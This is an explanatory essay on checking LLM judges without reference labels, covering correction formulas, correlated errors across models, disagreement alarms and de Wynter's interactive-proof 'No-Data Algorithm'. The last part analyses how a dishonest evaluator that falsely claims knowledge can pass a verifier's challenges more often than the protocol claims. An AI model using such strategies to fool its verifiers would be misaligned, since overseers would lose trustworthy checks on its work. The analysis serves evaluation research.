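Sensitivity is the share of good items the judge accepts, and specificity is the share of bad items it rejects. In simulations that kept the judge's error rates the same, *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) found that this correction remained unbiased when the share of good items differed between the old and new data.

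*Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) studies what happens when the error rates change. Suppose a judge had a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 80% in the old test. In West Frisian its specificity is the same, but it accepts only 70% of good replies. If 80% of the new replies are good, the judge accepts 60% of all replies, and the formula corrects this to 57%. The correction therefore increases the underestimate from 20 points to 23.

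Such changes can be large. Ameur and colleagues cite, but did not repeat, an earlier analysis of three judges that assessed recordings of AI agents using websites. The judges recognised 84% to 88% of successes in the shortest third of recordings, but only 18% to 48% in the longest third. Length may not be the cause, since longer recordings could differ in other ways. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) adds that a correction can fail even when the users' questions stay the same, for example when a new chatbot writes longer replies and the judge favours length. Its remedy is to check the correction against labels for each new chatbot.

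*When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* tested the transfer of confidence corrections between eight kinds of English task, including maths, summaries and code. Reweighting helped in an artificial case with enough overlap between old and new items, but made no difference between the real tasks because their questions shared too little vocabulary. Other borrowed corrections did better. A simple one fitted on the seven other tasks helped on average, as did one fitted on 16 labels from the new task. The first made confidence worse than no correction in 17% of cases and the second in 9%, but this gap is uncertain because each task had only 40 items and most of the judges were small.

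Some evidence across languages is also encouraging. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) fitted a correction on maths problems in one group of languages and tested it on another group. The average calibration error was 8 points, compared with 14 for the models' own probabilities, although the change of languages removed the method's formal guarantee. Maths is a favourable case because a problem keeps its answer in translation, whereas a sentence's grammar has to be judged separately in each language.

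### The weakest premise

Premise 2 is the weakest. Premise 4 has clear exceptions, but a formal proof of accuracy is available for few of the tasks people give to language models. Many more tasks resemble one that has references, and the results on judges and image classifiers show that evidence from a similar task can be useful.

The argument still proves something if "evidence" in premise 2 becomes "an estimate of accuracy that needs no assumption about the new labels". No number of references from elsewhere can supply such an estimate. A team that borrows an accuracy estimate from elsewhere is relying on an assumption, which is also de Wynter's complaint about people who presume that the judge knows. The team's assumption is at least more specific. A native speaker who reads 50 good replies could find that "the judge still accepts 90% of good replies" is false, but it isn't clear what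 result would count against "the judge knows West Frisian".

Ameur and colleagues also calculate what a team can conclude if it assumes nothing about the items its references don't cover. In their example, the references cover four-fifths of an agent's attempts, and the successes among those make up 44.5% of all attempts. The remaining fifth could all be failures or all be successes, so the overall success rate is between 44.5% and 64.5%. Extending the results from short attempts to long ones gave 43.1%, which is outside that range, and the true rate was 52.5%. By the same reasoning, if Dutch references cover none of the West Frisian replies, the share of acceptable replies could be anywhere from 0% to 100%.

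## What agreement and disagreement between evaluators can show

References from another task don't establish the West Frisian judge's accuracy, but the team can also collect more marks by asking other judges about the same replies, or asking the same judge again, and then compare the answers. This is common and takes little effort, and de Wynter uses an ensemble of judges as a baseline in his experiments.

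Even one evaluator's answers rule out some descriptions of its performance. Suppose it labels ten items and answers "a" four times and "b" six times. Corrada-Emmanuel describes its performance with three numbers: how many items are truly "a", how many of those it got right, and how many of the true "b" items it got right. A ten-item test allows 286 such descriptions. The evaluator can't be right about more than four "a" items or six "b" items, which leaves 210. (His text also prints 285 and 235 for these counts, but his formulas give 286 and 210.)

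The three numbers must also be consistent with each other. Suppose only one of the six "b" answers is right. The other five items are then truly "a", so if the test has seven true "a" items, the evaluator got at most two of them right, and a description with three correct "a" answers is impossible. Only 35 descriptions pass this check, one for each combination of the number of correct "a" answers (zero to four) and the number of correct "b" answers (zero to six). The checks eliminate 88% of the descriptions, but the remaining ones include one with every answer right and one with every answer wrong, so the accuracy could still be anything from 0% to 100%.

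### Swapping the true labels

Adding evaluators doesn't remove this ambiguity. Let *v* be a pattern of votes on one item, such as "accept, accept, reject". The probability of seeing it is

P(*v*) = P(*f* = 1) × P(*v* | *f* = 1) + P(*f* = 0) × P(*v* | *f* = 0)

In a second, hypothetical world, every item has the opposite true label but the evaluators cast the same votes. The two terms on the right swap places, so their sum stays the same. Each pattern of votes therefore has the same probability in both worlds, but an evaluator with accuracy *a* in the first has accuracy 1 − *a* in the second. No number of votes or evaluators is enough to distinguish the two worlds. The proof holds whether or not the evaluators are independent.

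Anyone who estimates accuracy from votes alone has to break this tie with an assumption, usually that most of the evaluators are right more often than wrong. This assumes far less than that an evaluator knows the labels, but it is still an assumption about the evaluators. If the chatbot always answers in either good Dutch or good West Frisian, the assumption would be false for evaluators that accept the Dutch and reject the West Frisian.

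### Accuracy from rates of agreement

With stronger assumptions, three evaluators are enough to reduce the possibilities to two. Suppose that half the replies are good, that each evaluator is as accurate on good replies as on bad ones, and that the evaluators err independently. Two evaluators agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their rate of agreement is

*q*₁₂ = *a*₁*a*₂ + (1 − *a*₁)(1 − *a*₂)

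which rearranges to

2*q*₁₂ − 1 = (2*a*₁ − 1)(2*a*₂ − 1)

One pair gives one equation with two unknowns. Agreement of 82% fits two evaluators that are both 90% accurate, but also a perfect evaluator paired with one that is 82% accurate. A third evaluator brings the total to three equations and three unknowns, and the solution for the first evaluator is

(2*a*₁ − 1)² = (2*q*₁₂ − 1)(2*q*₁₃ − 1) / (2*q*₂₃ − 1)

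If every pair agrees on 82% of the replies, the right-hand side is 0.64. So 2*a*₁ − 1 is either 0.8 or −0.8, and the accuracy is either 90% or 10%. The calculation also works when the evaluators differ in accuracy. Agreement rates of 74%, 66% and 62% imply accuracies of 90%, 80% and 70%, or of 10%, 20% and 30%.

Three evaluators that know nothing about West Frisian could agree just as often. Suppose half the replies are long, and good replies are no more likely to be long than bad ones. Each evaluator accepts long replies and rejects short ones, but independently does the opposite on 10% of replies. Any two still agree 82% of the time, because both follow length on 81% of the replies and both do the opposite on 1%. The formula again gives 90%, but each evaluator is right only half the time.

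Looking at the votes more closely wouldn't help the team tell the two cases apart, because in both, all three evaluators agree on 73% of the replies and each is the lone dissenter on 9%. In the second case, the 90% correctly describes how well the evaluators track length rather than quality. Their errors are then far from independent, since a long bad reply is likely to fool all three.

### Methods from medicine

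The best-known version of this approach comes from work on medical records. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate each observer's error rates when the patient's true response is unknown. Statisticians call this a latent class model because each item's class is hidden.

The calculation can start with majority votes as provisional labels. It counts how often each evaluator departs from them, then uses these error rates to work out how probable each label is for each item, giving more weight to evaluators that seem more accurate. It recalculates the error rates from these probabilities and repeats the cycle until the numbers settle. Dawid and Skene call the procedure slow but sure. *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings*, which describes a software package for such models, warns that the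 procedure often produces error rates of exactly 0 or 1. Such rates are seldom plausible, and some appear in Dawid and Skene's 1979 paper.

The model allows an evaluator to have different error rates for different labels, which matters for lenient judges. Suppose three judges each accept every good reply and half of the bad ones, with independent errors. If half the replies are good, each judge is 75% accurate and each pair agrees on 75% of the replies. The formula in the previous section would give an accuracy of 85%, because it assumes the judges are equally accurate on good and bad replies.

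Medical researchers needed such methods. Walter and Irwig report that about a third of medical articles evaluating diagnostic tests had no well-defined gold standard, the medical term for a trusted reference. They also warn that treating one observer, such as a senior clinician, as infallible biases the error rates that researchers calculate for everyone else.

Hui and Walter (1980), in *Estimating the error rates of diagnostic tests*, found that two tests are enough if researchers apply both to two populations in which the disease is not equally common. One can see why by counting. Each population gives one fewer independent count than there are patterns of results, because the counts must add up to the number of people tested. The unknowns are the prevalence in each population and two error rates for each test:

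| Design | Independent counts | Unknowns |
|---|---|---|
| Two tests, one population | 3 | 5 |
| Two tests, two populations | 6 | 6 |
| Three tests, one population | 7 | 7 |

*A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals* uses the last design as an example. Having as many counts as unknowns makes a solution possible, but only under the model's assumptions. *Evaluation of three 3ABC ELISAs for foot-and-mouth disease non-structural antibodies* lists the assumptions of Hui and Walter's model: the populations must differ in prevalence, each test must have the same error rates in both populations, and the tests must be independent given the animal's true status. The last assumption is hard to meet when several tests detect antibodies to the same viral protein, since an unusual animal could cause errors in all of them.

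The West Frisian team could copy Hui and Walter's design by having two judges mark replies from a strong chatbot and a weak one. The team would have to assume that the judges' error rates are the same for both chatbots and that the judges make their errors independently. The first assumption will probably fail if the weak chatbot makes cruder mistakes, because the judges will catch a larger share of them.

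Machine-learning researchers adapted the idea to classifiers. In 2014, Platanios, Blum and Mitchell used rates of agreement on unlabelled data to estimate classifiers' error rates. For two classifiers with error rates *e*₁ and *e*₂ that are both wrong on a share *e*₁₂ of the items, a yes-or-no task always satisfies

agreement = 1 − *e*₁ − *e*₂ + 2*e*₁₂

The same relation connects a judge's score with errors in its references. Three classifiers give three such equations but six unknowns, an error rate for each classifier and a rate of shared error for each pair. If errors are independent, each pair's shared rate is the product of its two individual rates (*e*₁₂ = *e*₁*e*₂), which removes three unknowns. *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data* (2017), which describes the 2014 method as an optimisation problem, adds logical constraints between labels. For example, a system that labels the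 same thing both a city and a person must have made at least one mistake.

With more evaluators, users can partly check the independence assumption. Four yes-or-no evaluators give 15 independent counts for nine unknowns, so some forms of dependence would show up as a poor fit. But if all four judged items by length and made independent errors in doing so, their votes would fit the model perfectly. The model fits a hidden division of the items that explains the votes, and here that division would be between long and short items.

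### Shared errors among language models

On tasks with reference answers, researchers have found that language models' errors are correlated rather than independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions with four options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong options at random. In a second collection of 349 models, on questions that mostly had ten options, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did accurate models from different companies.

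Majority voting gains little when errors coincide in this way. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when models got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 had the right answer to 98.4% of the questions, but no one could tell which one from the votes.

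A common way to express the loss is the effective number of independent votes. If *k* judges have an average correlation of *r* between their errors, it is

effective votes = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. The reference label for each of the 1,000 items was the majority view of 100 people. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine were equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes, and adding more similar judges could not raise that above about 2.6. Choosing judges from different companies hardly helped, and the most strongly correlated pair was Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

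The nine judges were unanimous on 319 of the items and wrong on 9.1% of those, whereas independent judges would have been wrong on about 0.02%. Unanimity was still useful evidence, because the majority was right 90.9% of the time when all nine agreed and only 63.1% when they didn't. But a user who assumed the judges were independent would be far too confident in their unanimous verdicts.

Kohli also tried the Dawid–Skene method on these votes. It was right on 70.7% of the items, compared with 72.0% for a plain majority vote. On a test of choosing the explanation that best fits a story, it was right 89.5% of the time and the majority vote 88.7%. The best single judge beat both methods on that test, but identifying the best judge requires reference labels.

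Kohli's panel included several older models. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested newer ones, among them GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5. Each judge saw two responses and picked the better one. These are the results on 400 pairs from RewardBench 2:

| Panel | Judges | Average accuracy | Error correlation | Effective votes | Majority accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
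| Small open models | 5 | 66% | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
| GPT, Claude and Grok | 3 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| Those three and three Gemini models | 6 | 89% | 0.44 | 1.9 | 90.0% |
| All of the above | 11 | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

The panel with the highest number of effectively independent votes was not the most accurate, because its extra independence came from adding weak judges. Two of the GPT, Claude and Grok judges made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent.

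Wrong references could explain much of that last result. When a reference is wrong, every judge that gives the right answer is marked wrong, so the judges appear to err together. If three judges were 96% accurate with independent errors, and 4% of the references were wrong, each judge would score about 92%. The apparent errors of any two judges would have a correlation of 0.46, and would coincide 6.5 times as often as if they were independent. The 4% is an assumption, but Kohli avoided RewardBench 2 because several of its categories have labels that come from language models.

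Hossain and colleagues tested the effect of wrong labels on a panel of ten open-model judges. Flipping up to 10% of the references at random moved the correlation only from 0.21 to 0.23. Those judges made so many errors that a few wrong references hardly mattered, but wrong references would matter more for judges that score 92%. Having people recheck the pairs on which all the strong judges contradict the reference would help settle the question. Kim and colleagues' results are open to the same doubt, because good models will agree on a "wrong" option whenever the answer key is mistaken.

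Shared errors can also make a comparison between two chatbots look more certain than it is. Ten judges that each mark the same 100 pairs produce 1,000 votes on only 100 items. Hossain and colleagues found a significant difference in 79% of their resampled sets of 100 pairs when they treated the votes as independent, but in 52% when they treated each pair as one observation.

The average correlation between judges can hide a weakness that some of them share. Hossain and colleagues found that if only a minority of the judges share a weakness, the average can fall even as the majority vote becomes less reliable. A team that chose a new panel for its lower average correlation could end up with worse labels.

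### What kappa measures

Cohen's kappa and Krippendorff's alpha correct for chance agreement, but not for agreement that comes from shared mistakes. In the example with 82% agreement and equal numbers of good and bad replies, chance agreement is 50%, and κ is 0.64 whether the evaluators are 90% accurate, 10% accurate, or judging replies by their length.

κ also depends on how common each label is. Take two judges that are 90% accurate on both kinds of reply and err independently. They agree on 82% of replies whatever the mix. If 95% of the replies are good, however, each judge accepts 86% of them and chance agreement rises to 76%, so κ falls from 0.64 to 0.25. A team that compared the two values might conclude that the judges had become worse, although their accuracy hadn't changed.

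Raw disagreement limits how accurate two judges can be on average, because when they disagree, they can't both be right. If they give different marks to 200 of 1,000 replies, they have made at least 200 errors between them, so their average accuracy can't be above 90%. Perfect agreement sets no such limit, since both judges could be right about everything, wrong about everything, or anything in between.

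### Alarms from disagreement

In *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges*, Corrada-Emmanuel (2025) uses this asymmetry to build an alarm. The user sets a standard, for example that every judge must be more than 80% accurate on good replies and on bad ones. A program then checks every possible answer key. If no key would let all the judges meet the standard, at least one of them must fall short.

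The West Frisian team can do this by hand. Its judge accepted 870 of the 1,000 replies. Suppose a second judge accepted 600, and both judges have an accuracy of at least *x* on good replies and on bad ones. Let *G* and *B* be the unknown numbers of good and bad replies. The second judge can't have recognised more than 600 good replies, so *xG* ≤ 600. The first can't have recognised more than 130 bad ones, so *xB* ≤ 130. Adding these gives 1,000*x* ≤ 730. At least one judge therefore has an accuracy of 73% or less on good replies or on bad ones, and the team can work this out without reading any West Frisian. If the second judge had also accepted 870, the limit would have been 100%, and the alarm could not have gone off at any setting.

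Corrada-Emmanuel illustrates the alarm with 25 pairs of chatbot answers from MT-Bench. One grader is a vote of MT-Bench's authors, and the other is GPT-4:

| Grader | First answer better | Second answer better | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench's authors | 5 | 10 | 10 |
| GPT-4 | 4 | 18 | 3 |

His two papers assign these rows to opposite graders. The paper on logical consistency includes an item-by-item list in which the authors' grades add up to 5, 10 and 10, which supports the assignment shown here. GPT-4's grades in that list add up to 5, 18 and 2, so one of the published counts for GPT-4 must be off by one.

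Both papers also overstate what the example shows. One concludes that at least one grader must be less than 50% accurate on some label, and the other says that any alarm set above 46% would go off. But if GPT-4 graded all 25 pairs correctly, the published counts comparing the two sets of grades imply that the authors were right on three of the four pairs where the first answer is better, ten of the 18 where the second is better, and all three ties. Their lowest accuracy on any label would be 56%, so an alarm set at 50% should not go off.

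The argument used for the West Frisian judges does give a valid limit. GPT-4 can't be right about more than four "first" grades or three ties, and the authors can't be right about more than ten "second" grades. So 25*x* is at most 17, and *x* is at most 68%. Because an answer key contains whole numbers of each label, the exact limit is two-thirds, which both graders could reach if the key had 6 "first" grades, 15 "second" grades and 4 ties. An alarm set at 70% would have been right to go off. Judged by a majority of human experts, the authors were right on only a quarter of the pairs where the first answer was better, and GPT-4 was right on about one in seven of the ties.

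Comparing totals can also miss disagreements on individual items. If two judges each call ten pairs "first" and ten pairs "tie", their totals are identical and this alarm does not go off, even if they disagree about every pair. Corrada-Emmanuel describes a more demanding version that compares the judges on each item and would catch this.

The alarm is never false if a correct answer key exists. It doesn't identify the judge at fault, and it can't detect a mistake that all the judges share. Corrada-Emmanuel suggests applying the same calculation to human experts who have produced an answer key by voting. Besides reporting that the experts agreed 80% of the time, for example, researchers would report the highest accuracy that all of them could have reached on every label. He proposes this as a minimum standard for such answer keys.

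### Ranking evaluators without references

A team choosing between judges may only need to know which is better. Jung and Lease (2012), in *Evaluating Classifiers Without Expert Labels*, tried to compare ten programs without expert labels, using the programs' own labels for 16,758 examples from a public competition. In one method, they picked one program at random for each example, treated its label as correct, scored all ten programs against those labels, and averaged the scores over 1,000 draws. The estimated scores correlated strongly with scores from expert judgments on three of four measures. This method typically did as well as the Dawid–Skene method, and significantly better than scoring against the majority vote.

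Dhurandhar, Nair and colleagues (2024), in *Ranking Large Language Models without Ground Truth*, start from the observation that both an expert and a moderately knowledgeable person can spot a novice. They have language models evaluate each other in groups of three to find the worst in each group, and repeat this to build a ranking. They report that their methods reliably recovered the true rankings in summarisation, multiple-choice and dialogue tasks, and give conditions under which the approach works.

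These results are encouraging, but shared errors can reverse a ranking. Suppose two judges are 80% accurate and make exactly the same mistakes, while a third is 95% accurate with independent errors. The first two always outvote the third, so when all three are scored against the majority, the first two get 100% and the third gets 77%. Jung and Lease mention a milder form of this in earlier work on search engines, where estimates made without human labels were less reliable for the best systems.

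Using one language model as the reference has a similar effect. Kim and colleagues scored models against a judge model's own answers and compared the results with scores from the real answer key. Each judge overrated models less accurate than itself because it marked their errors as correct when it had made the same ones. It underrated more accurate models because it marked their correct answers as wrong when its own answers were wrong. The method would therefore be least useful to a team that wants to know whether a new model is more accurate than its judge.

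### Consistency when the input changes

A team with only one judge can still compare the judge's marks on different versions of the same reply. Software testers have long done something similar. In 1982, Elaine Weyuker called attention to programs for which testers have no oracle, meaning no practical way to tell whether an output is correct. This is common because people often write a program to find an answer they don't have. In what is now called metamorphic testing, testers check a relation between outputs instead. For example, the sine of *x* equals the sine of 180° − *x*, so if a program gives 0.50 for 30° and 0.48 for 150°, a tester who knows neither sine can tell that at least one answer is wrong. Passing this check doesn't show that the answers are correct, since a program that returns 0.50 for every angle would also pass.

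To test a judge of West Frisian, the team could have it mark the replies twice, the second time with a blank line added to each reply or with the instructions reworded but their meaning unchanged. The team can then compare the two sets of marks as if they came from two judges. If 20% of the marks change, the judge's average accuracy over the two versions is at most 90%. If none change, its accuracy could still be anything. Swapping the two responses in a comparison is a similar test. It would expose a bias in all nine of Kohli's judges, which favoured the answer labelled "A" despite a prompt designed to prevent this.

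But consistency across prompts doesn't make a panel's errors independent. When Kohli reworded the prompt or reversed the order of the labels, the nine judges were still worth only 2.15 to 2.18 independent votes. Asking them to reason step by step made their errors more alike, and the figure fell to 1.94.

The simplest consistency check is to ask the same question again. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed runs in which 53 people on a graduate course asked language models difficult questions, repeating each question 50 times. On four-option science questions, GPT-4.1, the model de Wynter compared with native speakers, gave the same answer at least 80% of the time in 77% of cases, and that answer was wrong in 48% of those cases.

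Ding's figures imply that such strong self-agreement was only about 1.2 times as likely when GPT-4.1's usual answer was right as when it was wrong. For the smaller GPT-4.1 mini, when it reasoned step by step, the ratio was about 1.9. So repeating an answer is some evidence that it is correct, but the strength of that evidence depends on the model, and here it was weaker for the more consistent one. By shuffling the options, Ding found that some of the consistency came from a preference for certain answer positions. A smaller check on three Claude models also found strong self-agreement on wrong answers.

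Consistency may be more useful for choosing between models. *Evaluating LLMs Without Oracle Feedback* uses a second model to check whether a language model's labels are consistent. It reports that the ratio of consistent to inconsistent labels correlated strongly with accuracy for four models on ten data sets. The correlation was measured on data sets with known answers, so a team without known answers has to assume that it holds for its own task.

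A team can learn more from changes that should alter the mark. Shuffling the words of a long West Frisian reply will almost certainly ruin its grammar, and the team can do this without knowing the language. If the judge accepts the shuffled version, that mark is wrong, whether or not the original was good. A judge that accepts most originals and rejects the shuffled versions is responding to word order, not just vocabulary. It could still miss a wrong verb ending, because shuffling produces much cruder errors than a chatbot is likely to make.

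## Questioning the evaluator: the No-Data Algorithm

When the West Frisian team shuffles a reply's words, it chooses the change and knows how the mark should respond. In de Wynter's No-Data Algorithm, the evaluator makes the change and must produce a new item that resembles the one it labelled. A verifier then questions the evaluator about the resemblance, and nobody supplies a correct label.

### Interactive proofs

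The algorithm takes its form from interactive proofs. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) describes these as exchanges in which a powerful prover makes a claim and a weaker verifier questions it before deciding whether to accept it. Suppose Ben is colour-blind and Anna tells him that two balls, which look identical to him, have different colours. Ben holds them behind his back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, and asks Anna whether he did. She is always right if the colours differ, but if they are the same she can only guess, and her chance of being right ten times in a row is 1 in 1,024.

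An interactive proof must be complete and sound. Completeness means that an honest prover can convince the verifier of a true claim. Soundness means that no prover, whatever its strategy, can convince the verifier of a false claim except with a small probability. *iSMC* (2026), a paper on software for checking system designs, formally defines the honest prover and the verifier as programs, of which only the verifier makes random choices.

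De Wynter based his protocol on one that László Babai introduced in 1985, in which the wizard Merlin tries to convince King Arthur that a claim is true, and Merlin can see Arthur's coin tosses. De Wynter also calls his protocol a type of zero-knowledge proof, which teaches the verifier nothing except that the claim is true. Ben, for instance, never learns which ball is red. But de Wynter adds that his protocol always reveals its secrets, so the name fits loosely.

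Ben can't see the colours, but he can mark Anna's answers because he knows whether he swapped the balls. In the No-Data Algorithm, the rubric serves the same purpose for the verifier.

### The protocol step by step

The evaluator and the verifier both have an item *x* and the rubric *C*. Neither receives the aggregator σ. The evaluator claims to know the true map *f* = σ*C*, and since everyone has *C*, this amounts to claiming that it knows σ. For each item, the protocol runs as follows:

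1. The evaluator produces a similar item *x*′ and a label that it claims *x* and *x*′ share. It can't change either one afterwards.
2. The verifier chooses one of two challenges at random, each with probability 1/2.
3. If the evaluator fails the challenge, the protocol stops and the item counts as a failure.
4. If it passes, the two start again with a new *x*′. After *r* passes, the item counts as a success.

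When an item fails, the algorithm flips its label with probability φ, which the user sets. After the last item, it returns the labels and the success rate, which is the share of items that passed every round. De Wynter used three rounds. The number of calls is proportional to the number of items times the number of rounds, but the user can run the algorithm on a sample, since its main purpose is to test the evaluator.

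The rubric challenge checks whether *C*(*x*′) = *C*(*x*), which means that *x*′ must get the same answer as *x* on every criterion.

The structure challenge looks at how those answers came about. It uses a longer rubric, *C̄*, that splits compound criteria into their parts, so that "A or B, but not both" becomes A, B and the combination. Every relevant part *s* of *x* must then have a counterpart *t* in *x*′ with the same answers:

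for every *s* in *x* there is a *t* in *x*′ such that *c*(*s*) = *c*(*t*) for every criterion *c* in *C̄*

De Wynter wants both challenges because two items can get the same answer on a compound criterion for different reasons. He lets the relevant parts vary with the task.

### One string through the protocol

De Wynter's first experiment labels strings of zeros and ones by three criteria:

- The string has an even number of ones.
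- It starts with a zero or contains 10101, but not both.
- It has more than five ones.

The label is the majority vote of the three criteria. For example, the string *x* = 0110101110 has six ones, so it meets the first and last criteria. It fails the second because it starts with a zero and contains 10101. The rubric output is therefore 101, and the true label is 1.

The table shows three strings that an evaluator might offer as *x*′. For the structure challenge, every run of consecutive characters counts as a relevant part.

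| String | Even number of ones | Starts with 0 | Contains 10101 | More than five ones | Rubric output | Challenges passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0110101110 (*x*) | yes | yes | yes | yes | 101 | |
| 0101011110 | yes | yes | yes | yes | 101 | both |
| 1111110000 | yes | no | no | yes | 101 | rubric only |
| 0101011111 | no | yes | yes | yes | 001 | structure only |

The string 1111110000 has the right rubric output for the wrong reason, because it fails the middle criterion by meeting neither half of it. It fails the structure challenge because it doesn't contain 10101. The last string has seven ones, so its rubric output differs from that of *x*. But its first nine characters have six ones, start with a zero and contain 10101, so they are a counterpart for the whole of *x*. The smaller parts of *x* have counterparts in the string too.

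If only whole strings counted as relevant parts, any string that passed the structure challenge would also pass the rubric challenge, since *C̄* includes all the criteria in *C*. The two challenges would then not be the separate tests that de Wynter's proof requires.

### The claimed error of (1/4)ʳ

De Wynter claims that a lying evaluator passes all *r* rounds with probability (1/4)ʳ. For three rounds that is about 1.6%, so his July note puts the chance of catching a liar at about 98%. His proof considers a liar that has prepared an *x*′ for one challenge and could pass the other only by luck.

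The liar's chances are better than that. If the verifier picks the challenge that the liar prepared for, the liar passes for certain. If the verifier picks the other, the liar passes with some probability *q*. So

P(pass one round) = 1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × *q*

which is at least 1/2. An evaluator that always offered strings like 1111110000 would survive three rounds with probability (1/2)³, or 12.5%, and the verifier would catch it 87.5% of the time. A figure of 1/4 would be right if the liar had only an even chance of passing the challenge it had prepared for and no chance of passing the other, but the proof assumes that it can pass the first.

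One of de Wynter's experiments supports this. He used a decision tree, a simple program that sorts items by a series of yes-or-no questions, in the role of an evaluator that pretends to know the aggregator. The tree could produce the three rubric answers but not necessarily the more detailed ones. Out of 498 strings, it succeeded on 17.0% (about 85) in a run with label flips and 15.1% (about 75) in a run without. A success rate of (1/4)³ would give about 8 successes, and (1/2)³ would give about 62. If the rounds were independent, the tree passed each one 53% to 55% of the time. It would have the same pass rate if it always passed one challenge and passed the other 7% to 11% of the time.

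Another liar, which could find a string with the same label as *x* but had no other information, did much worse. It succeeded on 0.6% and 0.2% of items, within the claimed limit. The claim still fails, because soundness has to hold for every strategy. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* likewise separates guarantees that cover every prover strategy from those that only limit the average error.

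The mistake is easy to correct, since six rounds give the error that de Wynter claims for three. But extra rounds also penalise honest evaluators that sometimes make mistakes. One that passes each round 90% of the time gets through three rounds on 73% of items and six rounds on 53%. De Wynter tested a tree that had the correct answers but was set to fail one time in ten, and the success rate was only 44% to 51%. He sketches a more lenient version that accepts rubric answers that are close enough, but this would also make it easier for a dishonest evaluator to pass.

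### Results on binary strings

For the main experiment, de Wynter trained a decision tree on the rubric above and gave o3-mini a description of the same rubric with five examples. He then tested both on 498 strings under that rubric and 498 under another. The second rubric had three criteria: containing 111, ending in a one and containing 110001. For the second set, the verifier, a program that applied the criteria exactly, switched to the new rubric while the evaluators kept using the first. This simulated an evaluator that falsely claims to know the labels.

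| Evaluator | Verifier's rubric | Accuracy before the algorithm | Accuracy after it | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | Same | 62.2% | 62.2% | 100.0% |
| Decision tree | Different | 54.2% | 52.8% | 4.8% |
| o3-mini | Same | 99.8% | 97.6% | 81.3% |
| o3-mini | Different | 60.6% | 59.0% | 28.0% |

For each evaluator, the success rate was much lower when the verifier had a different rubric. De Wynter takes this to confirm that the algorithm detects false claims to knowledge. Accuracy alone would have been a poor test of the decision tree's knowledge, because the tree was only eight points less accurate on the problem it didn't know.

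On the rubric they knew, the tree had a perfect success rate with 38% of its labels wrong, while o3-mini had a lower success rate with one label wrong out of 498. A team that chose the evaluator with the higher success rate would have picked the tree. About 93 of o3-mini's items failed, and nearly all of those had correct labels.

The evaluator's success rate also depends on how it finds its similar item. In the table, o3-mini only had to pick a string from five candidates, at least one of which met the criteria. When it had to write the string itself, its success rate under the same rubric fell to about 55%, although its own labels were just as accurate. In one such run, the program flipped every failed label, and accuracy dropped from 99.8% to 54.0%.

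Three other models in that version of the test had higher success rates under the rubric that wasn't in their prompts. GPT-4o succeeded on about 6% of items under the rubric in its prompt and 34% under the other. The figures were about 12% and 18% for DeepSeek, and 13% and 16% for a small Qwen model. These models were at most 61% accurate even under the rubric in their prompts, so de Wynter expected low success rates, but he didn't expect them to be lower under that rubric. The other rubric may be easier to match by luck, since a short string seldom contains 110001 and two strings will usually agree on that criterion. When GPT-4o picked from candidates instead, its success rate was higher under the rubric in its prompt, as expected, at 29% compared with 11% under the other.

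### Results on West Frisian replies

De Wynter split his 1,015 West Frisian entries into 500 for training and 515 for testing. GPT-4.1 labelled each reply, wrote a paraphrase to serve as *x*′ and, as verifier, marked the texts against the six criteria. For the false claim to knowledge, the evaluator used a different rubric, which required among other things that the reply be in Dutch and mention Dutch culture as often as possible. The verifier kept the original. De Wynter also tested Qwen 2.5 VL 7B, a small model that shows no sign of being proficient in West Frisian, with GPT-4.1 as its verifier. These are the results with φ = 0.1:

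| Evaluator | Evaluator's rubric | Accuracy after the algorithm | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | Same as the verifier's | 76.9% | 86.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | Different | 50.7% | 1.2% |
| Qwen | Same as the verifier's | 55.5% | 35.0% |
| Qwen | Different | 49.7% | 2.1% |

The algorithm is evidently good at detecting an evaluator that follows a different rubric. For example, a paraphrase written to a rubric that requires Dutch will fail with a verifier that expects West Frisian. This is useful because a judge may misread its instructions. But the West Frisian team's judge has the right rubric, and the team's main worry is that the judge may be unable to apply it.

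Qwen's result with the right rubric is closer to that situation and is the paper's best evidence for the algorithm. Qwen, the weaker model, had a much lower success rate, and its failures provided some information about individual labels. When de Wynter raised φ from 0.1 to 0.7, so that the program flipped more of Qwen's failed labels, accuracy rose from 55.5% to 62.5%. More than half of those failed labels were therefore probably wrong.

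For GPT-4.1, the same change lowered accuracy from 76.9% to 72.4%. Before any flips, about 393 of its 515 labels were correct (76.3%). With φ = 0.7, the program flipped about 48 labels and left about 373 correct, so roughly 34 of the flipped labels had been right and 14 wrong. If those 48 are typical of the failed items, about 71% of the failed labels were correct, compared with about 77% of the labels that passed. The 71% is uncertain because there were so few flips, but a pass was clearly very weak evidence that a particular label was right. About 104 of GPT-4.1's roughly 122 wrong labels passed, whereas about two would have passed with an error of (1/4)³.

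De Wynter also states a theorem about accuracy after the flips. For an evaluator with accuracy α, it gives the figure

1 − (1 − α)(1 − φ + φ(1/4)ʳ)

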